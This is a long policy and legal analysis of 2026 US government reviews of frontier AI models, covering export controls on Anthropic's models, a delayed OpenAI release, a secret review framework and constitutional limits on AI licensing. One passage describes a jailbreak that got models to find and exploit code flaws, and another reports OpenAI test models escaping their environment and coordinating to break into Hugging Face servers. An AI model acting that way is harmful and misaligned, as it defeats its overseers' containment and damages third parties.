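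Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any power that other laws give to federal agencies, so an official who could already restrict a model under another law still could. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if the government kept a model for 60 days.

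The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find those risks.

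### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, the public version of its more capable model Mythos 5. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power from another law to restrict both models. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get an export license before sharing either model with any foreign national, anywhere in the world.

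The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company without a public rulemaking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the secrecy of the reviews.

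In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

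Researchers at Amazon found the technique. Anthropic said it amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Tom's Hardware reported that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Outsiders could not check the government's side, because Anthropic had received only verbal evidence and the government had published none.

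The government had also seen Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers were among those who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat them. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking skills, though no one had claimed that narrower jailbreaks didn't exist. Anthropic still lost its whole market in one evening, despite having cooperated before release. A broadcaster with a renewed license has more protection, because the FCC must prove its charges at a hearing before revoking the license.

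Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a limited group of organizations. Federal agencies chose the organizations and did not disclose their names or the selection criteria, according to Protect Democracy. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 was cleared for US organizations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

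Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic added a safeguard against the Amazon researchers' technique, and CAISI, the federal testing center, reviewed the model's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

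OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it started with a preview for a small group of partners instead. The company said the government had requested this, and Altman called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

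Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed to limit the model to government-vetted partners, but it made that claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations they can't yet prove. Telling the government who will receive a model is much less restrictive than needing its permission for each recipient. The strongest evidence that officials chose who received a model concerns Mythos 5, where the order for Anthropic to stop was already in force.

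Nobody has pointed to a legal order that required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The government's request resembles the informal pressure that FCC officials have put on broadcasters. It came two weeks after the government showed, in Anthropic's case, what it could do to a company's leading model. OpenAI may also have seen a benefit in a gradual launch, but judging by Altman's reaction, the company is unlikely to have chosen one without the request.

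### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers expected to read it. A White House official replied that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

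On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited learned nothing about the framework's contents. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

Most public information about the rules comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in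 charge.

Officials also asked companies for models as close to public release as possible. Tests on an early version may not apply to the product people eventually use, but testing this late leaves little time to fix the problems found. If a problem requires retraining, the developer has to postpone the launch or release the model with a weaker remedy, such as a filter on its answers.

The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open models. Review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. The administration may have wanted to avoid burdening American open developers while Chinese companies publish strong models. That is a reason for a lighter review, but it doesn't make the models less dangerous.

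### Where the review stands in December 2026

The framework remains voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October, and lists which models it covers and which companies have seen it among the open questions. Little is public about later releases, and the best-documented case is the voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra. Because the tests and results are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated Astra as it had treated GPT-5.6, or whether it asked Google and Anthropic for the same access to their later models.

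In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published the following deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
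|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

These deadlines are easier to check than anything published about the June reviews, because a company either has an auditor on January 1 or it doesn't. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so a company could meet every deadline without making any model safer.

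### Compared with a broadcast license

Officials in 2026 had at least as much freedom as the FCC has under its public-interest standard, and they had to explain themselves less.

| | Broadcast license | 2026 review of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Public interest, convenience, and necessity", in a published law | A secret cyber threshold for entering the review and no published test for passing it |
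| Reasons | Written decisions in contested cases | Only a general concern in the letter to Anthropic, with no published findings |
| Term | Up to eight years | Up to 30 days of government access, then no set limit on the trusted-partner stage |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the federal courts | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Outside challengers | Petitions to deny | No known procedure |

The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the benchmark could become a defined test for the companies that know it. But it only determines which models the government reviews. If a model scored 80 against a threshold of 70, its developer would know that the government wants to examine it, but not what safeguards the government would accept. The FCC's standard is also vague, but lawyers can read a century of decisions to see which stations lost their licenses and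 why.

Without a fixed term, a developer doesn't have to wait years for renewal, and officials can respond to a new jailbreak the day they hear of it. But the developer also can't count on keeping its model on the market for any set period. That uncertainty may be worse than a predictable month of testing for a company that must persuade hospitals and banks to build on its models.

Anthropic complied with the June 12 letter and negotiated instead of suing. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. Negotiating quickly suited the company, but it left other developers without a court ruling on what the government may do.

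Outsiders are in a weaker position than WLBT's viewers, who could at least read the fairness doctrine that the station was supposed to follow. In August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and on September 1 it had to sue for them. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) records that the group also sought a preliminary injunction. The group is not asking for the classified benchmark. It argues that the other records lose their value within weeks, because each new model brings another round of secret decisions.

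### What the reviews changed

The reviews delayed and narrowed access. Users lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and most people had to wait for GPT-5.6 while selected partners used it.

There is much less evidence of greater safety. The main documented change is Anthropic's new classifier, a program that detects attempts to use the Amazon researchers' technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but may also block legitimate requests more often, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

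That is a real improvement, but the figure covers only one technique, and an attacker using a different one might get through every time. The classifier also hinders people who defend computer systems, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are attacks that use this technique. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the honest requests would stop 99 attacks and nearly 10,000 honest requests.

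It is also unclear how much the export controls contributed to the fix. Anthropic was already monitoring Fable 5 for jailbreaks and kept customers' data for 30 days partly to fix any it found, so it might have built the classifier after hearing from Amazon even without the controls. The controls did give it a strong reason to finish quickly. At most, the evidence supports the claim that they sped up the repair and perhaps made it more thorough.

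There is even less evidence about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI's report on the model lists no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. The trusted partners may have used the extra days to repair their own software. That would be a good reason for a delay, but no public information links the delay to a particular repair.

Claims that the reviews prevented harm are even harder to assess, because a prevented attack leaves no trace. Officials could publish indirect evidence, such as the number of serious software flaws that partners fixed before a model's public release. A two-week delay was probably worthwhile if partners fixed hundreds of serious flaws in that time, but probably not if they fixed only two. The administration could collect these figures through GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse it launched in July for companies and agencies to share software vulnerabilities, though it did not name the participants.

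The claimed damage is uncertain too. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Two delays of less than three weeks each are too short to show whether that is happening. Customers may react more to the risk of another sudden shutdown than to the days they lost in June.

The government's reviews would have come too late to stop the most serious AI security incident of the summer, because they examine nearly finished models and the incident began during internal testing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to outside investigators cited by Protect Democracy, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

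OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident within about six weeks, and the investigators it had invited in published their own in the same period. OpenAI planned to restrict its models' internet access, isolate its test environments and monitor its agents more closely. These changes are broader than the one new classifier, and OpenAI announced them after an embarrassing public failure, with no license at stake. The incident may have improved safety at OpenAI more than the government's request about GPT-5.6 did, though that depends on whether the company carries out its plans.

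### Whether the reviews amount to licensing

De facto licensing means that developers need government approval in practice, though no law requires it. The administration formally maintains that it does not license models. It calls the framework voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory permit. Lutnick's remark about working to "approve" Fable 5 is in tension with that position, as is the June 12 letter, which did require a license, but only for sharing two models with foreign nationals.

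The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In its view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's limited release shows that the threat worked. It adds that the administration does not deserve the benefit of the doubt because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Yet it accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Conner wrote both this article and the October analysis, so they do not independently support the same conclusion.

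The article calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. That goes too far legally, since the department used a different law and the order left such powers alone. But the phrase is fair as a description of what developers could expect, because a company that read on June 2 that there would be no preclearance had good reason to be surprised on June 12.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, instead attributes companies' cooperation to the fear of bad publicity that he and Frazier described. A company with that fear might submit to review even if it did not fear officials. This could explain why OpenAI shared Astra before release. It explains the GPT-5.6 delay less well, because OpenAI had already shown the government the model and its plans and still held back the launch when officials asked.

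The clearest test would come if a leading developer refused such a request and released its model anyway. If officials did nothing, the system would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. Until then, "de facto licensing" reasonably describes what the developers of the most capable closed models faced in June and July. It is much less certain that the term fits later releases, and it doesn't fit open models or smaller companies, which the framework apparently leaves out.

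A Just Security article written soon after the order questions whether the largest developers are simply victims of this power. It describes a "Chokepoint State", in which officials govern by controlling access to things everyone needs and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. A few large developers gain from this arrangement because they help write the rules and can become gatekeepers themselves. As evidence, the article cites a law firm that advised companies to approach agencies early so that they would be well placed to be selected as trusted partners.

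Later events support part of this argument. Three large developers commented on the framework before other companies could see it. The article also raised the possibility that a model might stay with the government and its partners indefinitely, but both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks. Anthropic's treatment also complicates the argument, because officials shut down its newest models in an evening even though it was among the best-connected developers in the country. Insiders may have more influence over the rules, but that may not protect them from the officials who apply those rules.

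Open-source developers have a different complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left them out of the August preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The exclusion of open models does not settle these developers' concerns, because the leaked assurance is only that the framework does not restrict open models "once they've been released". A developer about to publish its weights most needs to know what officials can do before release, and without the text it has to rely on anonymous accounts of one sentence.

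Some of the companies under review want a mandatory process. Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single lab should make such decisions alone. This is compatible with Altman's opposition to required approval, since a law could require companies to have their models tested without letting the government block a release. Anthropic went further in its statement announcing that it had shut off Fable 5, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

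The Center for American Progress wants a similar, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule the president. These safeguards would address the complaints about secrecy and appeals, but they would not by themselves establish how safe a model has to be. Officials could publish every decision and defend each one in court, yet still leave the next company unsure what is required, as the FCC has often done with broadcasters.

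## Whether a broad AI licensing law would survive in court

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law: "No frontier model may be deployed unless the agency finds deployment in the public interest." Developers could challenge the law itself in court, or wait until the agency refused a model and challenge the refusal. The law would probably survive, unless judges decided that releasing a model is a form of speech. Individual refusals would be easier to overturn, because the law gives the agency so little to base a decision on.

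### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress, which may not hand that power to an agency. Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts look for a general policy the agency must pursue and for limits on its authority. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such guidance only twice, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

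*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Carriers must pay into the fund, and Congress set no maximum. For early 2022, the FCC set the rate at 25.2 percent of their projected revenue. A nonprofit called Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the FCC could collect only what was "sufficient" for the subsidies, and that the statute defined who could receive them and for which services.

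The same statute lets the FCC add principles that protect the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Court read this power as limited, because any addition had to be consistent with the rest of the statute. A one-sentence AI law would have no other provisions to limit the phrase. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI) points out that the Court upheld earlier "public interest" laws because the surrounding text gave enough guidance. The Court also expects more guidance when an agency's decisions can affect the whole economy, as decisions about frontier models might.

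The AI law would therefore be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the Communications Act was in 1943, when the Court upheld the FCC's standard. Still, a court with doubts would be more likely to narrow the law than to strike it down. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* notes that Kagan upheld the FCC's powers partly by reading them narrowly. Judges could do the same with the AI law by holding that "public interest" covers dangerous capabilities but not a model's effect on jobs or elections.

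### Who decides what the law means

For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent. In January 2025 a federal appeals court used this approach to reject the FCC's net neutrality rules, holding that the agency had misclassified broadband providers.

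Under the AI law, courts would be most likely to reject the agency's readings of "frontier model" and "deployed". Suppose the agency decided that a developer deploys a model when its own staff use it to write code. If a court thought the word meant release to customers, the agency would lose control over internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. *Loper Bright* would matter less for "public interest", because the Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave a judgment to an agency. Judges then check only the limits of the agency's discretion and the quality of its reasoning.

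Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar under its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that those words did not clearly authorize such a large change.

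Mark and Scher (2025), two researchers who support approval requirements, have "no doubt" that the doctrine applies to AI licensing. Their legal analysis, *Governing AI R&D*, points out that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They are right that the issue is significant, but the one-sentence law plainly authorizes the agency to block a deployment. The doctrine would become a problem if the agency demanded something else in return for approval, such as limits on training or payments to workers who lose their jobs.

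Mark and Scher also conclude that no existing agency has the power to license models. Yet the Commerce Department used an export-control law to take Fable 5 off the market. The paper does not analyze that approach, and Anthropic never challenged it in court. Mark and Scher may still be right about the law, but their conclusion was a poor guide to what officials could do in practice.

### Reasons for each refusal

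A court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a decision fails this test if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an implausible explanation.

The first ground would help a developer little, because the one-sentence law lists no factors. The other three would still protect the developer. If the agency refused a model because of a jailbreak, it would have to explain why the jailbreak mattered and why it had approved a competitor's model with the same weakness. Anthropic never received that explanation about GPT-5.5. But a court that finds the agency's reasons inadequate usually sends the decision back, and the agency can then refuse again with better reasons.

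A developer might also claim that unequal treatment violated its right to equal protection. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a homeowner pursue such a claim because her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from her in exchange for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. Mark and Scher think AI developers would rarely win such a claim, because the agency needs only a rational basis for the difference.

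They worry more about speed. For a major rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second White House review 90 more. That is 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. They would exempt an AI agency from both the reviews and the comment period. Dropping only the White House reviews would save up to 180 days and keep the comments, which give the agency evidence it may need in court.

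### Fair notice

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside FCC indecency orders because the broadcasters had not had fair notice that brief expletives or nudity could break the rules. Celebrities had sworn during live award shows on Fox in 2002 and 2003, and an ABC drama had briefly shown a woman's naked buttocks. In 2004 the FCC announced that even a single expletive could be indecent, and it then applied the stricter policy to the earlier broadcasts. ABC stations faced about $1.24 million in fines. The Court did not decide whether the policy itself violated the First Amendment.

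The AI law would probably survive a similar challenge, because its main requirement, that developers get approval before deploying a frontier model, is clear. A refusal applies only to the future, and the developer then knows that it may not release the model. The *Fox* decision would protect a developer that released a small model in good faith and learned afterwards that the agency considered it a frontier model. It would also help a company that the agency punished for conduct nobody had told it to avoid. An agency can therefore use a vague law much more safely to refuse permission than to punish a company afterwards.

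### Blocked releases and withdrawn licenses

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

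A developer must first show that it has an interest the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor with a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it, because the contract did not guarantee renewal. A developer applying for its first license would have a similar problem, since the one-sentence law does not guarantee approval. A developer that already had a license would be in a stronger position. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend the license of an uninsured driver after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, as when they seize spoiled food.

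Mark and Scher call the due-process concerns "negligible" in their summary but later acknowledge that a court might require a hearing before the agency withdraws a license. They suggest licenses that expire, so that developers have no permanent claim to them. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since shown that a company can have due-process rights without a permanent claim.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

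In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company learned of this by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic's challenges went to two courts.

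In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. Aug. 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public. Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance". The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written one business day after he ordered the designation, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo also included a warning that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government dropped that claim after Anthropic explained that it cannot reach models already running on the department's systems. The day after the designation, the memo's author told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

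Lin held that the department had gone beyond its statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. She also found that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without giving it a chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic did not need a right to any particular contract. Lin relied on an appeals court decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. An AI agency that publicly called a developer dangerous and barred it from releasing models could face the same due-process claim, even if the developer's license had expired.

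Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in the second case, where a similar argument succeeded.

Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other statute on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government tasks more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. It found no due-process violation because the department had promptly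 notified Anthropic and let it contest the decision. It rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term rather than because it supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

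Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. His reason was that it had reversed panel rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

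The appeals ruling would help a licensing agency less than it helps the Pentagon, because a department that buys software can insist on terms that suit it, while an agency that refuses a license stops a company from selling to anyone. Lin similarly accepted that the Pentagon could choose its supplier but held that the wider ban was an exercise of government power over the company, which courts review more strictly.

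The appeals ruling should still worry people who want licensing to make AI safer, because the majority treated restrictions that Anthropic had built into its model as part of the security risk. Under the one-sentence law, an agency could likewise find that a model that refuses certain military or police requests does not serve the public interest. The developer might then have to remove a safeguard to get its license.

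The California ruling also depended heavily on what officials had written about their motives, and ABC's injunction followed public threats. An agency that quietly refused a model "in the public interest" would leave a developer with much less evidence of retaliation.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment is the greatest threat to the one-sentence law. Congress can require a license for a model much as it does for a drug if the model is only a product. But if releasing a model is speech, the license is a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and courts are very suspicious of prior restraints.

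Mark and Scher consider the parts of a model separately. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. A federal court treated source code as speech for a similar reason in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, though the decision does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher think the weights are probably not speech, because they are numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. The outputs probably are speech, at least when a person uses a model to write something. Readers also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

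The parts are hard to separate this neatly because a model's main function is to produce language. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If courts adopted Mark and Scher's division, a company that publishes weights, which cannot be recalled, could have a weaker free-speech claim than one that sells access to a chatbot.

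When a license does restrict speech, the Court has generally required clear standards, a prompt decision and a way to challenge that decision in court, and has made the government justify a refusal. The one-sentence law has no standard beyond "public interest", sets no deadline and does not assign the burden of proof. Developers could sue the agency through ordinary procedures, but that would not fix these defects. Because Mark and Scher assume licensing would come with clear standards, they expect courts to accept it, so their conclusion does not extend to this law.

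They also suggest, too broadly, that a license doesn't need these safeguards if it doesn't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which they cite, the Court relaxed the procedural requirements for park permits but still required adequate standards to guide officials.

Courts may also see safety tests as regulating content, because a test for instructions to make a pathogen, for example, depends on what the model's text means. The government would then have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule limited to weapons might pass. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. A "public interest" standard is much harder to defend as narrow, because it could cover almost anything a model might write.

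Broadcasters lost similar arguments in the *NBC* and *Red Lion* cases because broadcast frequencies are scarce. Five years after *Red Lion*, the Court refused to let Florida require newspapers to print replies from the candidates they criticized. AI models, like newspapers, do not depend on scarce frequencies. Computing chips are scarce, but the market allocates them, and a shortage does not require officials to decide which models people may use.

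### Repairing the law

Congress could fix most of these weaknesses without giving up licensing.

| Weakness | Change to the law |
|---|---|
| Too little guidance for the agency | State the law's purpose and list the harms that count, such as help with biological weapons |
| Disputes over the words | Define "frontier model" and "deployed", and authorize the agency to update the definitions by rule |
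| Unclear powers | Name each power, including any over internal use |
| Arbitrary refusals | Require written findings and an explanation when similar models get different treatment |
| Penalties without notice | Punish only violations of requirements published beforehand |
| Sudden loss of a license | Hold a hearing first or, in an emergency, within days afterwards |
| Unlawful restraint on speech | Set a deadline, make the agency prove the danger, provide quick court review and forbid judgments about lawful opinions |
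| Retaliation | Bar the agency from considering a company's public statements or the customers and uses it declines |

Because a list of harms could miss a new danger, Congress could let the agency add harms by rule if they are as serious as those listed. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Consumers' Research*, where the FCC's added principles had to be consistent with those Congress had written.

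The deadline is harder to set. If the agency had 30 days and had to prove the danger, it might have to approve a model it had not finished testing. Once the developer published the weights, the agency could not undo the release by revoking its approval, so for open releases Congress might let the agency ask a judge for a short extension. The judge would want evidence of a specific danger, and the agency would have little unless it had begun testing before the developer applied.

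## Licensing with defined safety tests

Congress gave nuclear and drug regulators legal tests almost as short as the one it gave the FCC. Both regulators still make companies do years of safety work before they can operate a reactor or sell a drug, so short wording alone can't explain why broadcast licensing changed so little.

### How two short tests gained force

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government may license a reactor if it finds that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The act doesn't specify how much protection is adequate. In 1968 a federal appeals court called the law "virtually unique" in how much it left to the licensing agency. That agency was then the Atomic Energy Commission, and since 1975 it has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

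The agency filled the gap with engineering rules. A 1974 rule covers accidents in which a broken pipe drains cooling water from the reactor core. The emergency cooling system must keep the metal tubes around the fuel at or below 2,200°F, and no more than 17 percent of the tubes' thickness may oxidize. Engineers can calculate both values for a proposed reactor years before construction begins.

The applicant has to supply those calculations. NuScale, which designs small reactors, filed about 12,000 pages with the NRC and put the cost of its design and application at more than $500 million. The applicant also bears the burden of proof, so the NRC can reject an application for missing evidence without showing that the reactor is dangerous. In January 2022 it rejected an application from Oklo, another reactor company, because Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents and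 safety systems.

The agency also has the staff to check what it receives. In 2024 it had roughly 2,800 employees to oversee 94 power reactors and other users of nuclear material, and it based at least two inspectors at each plant. The FCC of the late 1970s had far fewer people per station.

Drug regulation took longer to develop. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more data. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, based on "adequate and well-controlled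 investigations". FDA regulations then explained what a well-controlled study needs, such as a valid comparison group.

The FDA applied the new test to drugs it had let onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Of 302 applications for new kinds of drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012, the FDA approved 151 on the first attempt and another 71 after the companies tried again (Sacks et al., 2014, *Journal of the American Medical Association*). The FCC refused about one station renewal in 1,000 in the 1960s and early 1970s. Renewing an existing station is a different decision from admitting a new drug, but the FDA's applicants had more reason to fear a refusal, and they could often learn from it what evidence was missing.

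Expert staff and technical rules don't guarantee good decisions. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked.

Broad wording is therefore only part of the FCC's problem. The NRC's "adequate protection" standard is also vague, but it concerns one subject, safety, and engineers can measure much of what affects it. "Public interest" could refer to news, competition, localism or good taste, so even a large expert staff would not know what to measure. The FCC also asked for little evidence, especially after it cut the renewal form to a postcard.

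### Whether reactor licensing blocked too much

Critics argue that the NRC's caution kept useful reactors from being built. According to President Trump's May 2025 order on reforming the commission, companies had completed 133 reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorized since. Those two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

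Licensing cannot explain all of that decline. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, but utilities finished only the two at Vogtle. The owners of two others in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the rest were never started, partly because natural gas had become cheap. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulations explained only part of the increase.

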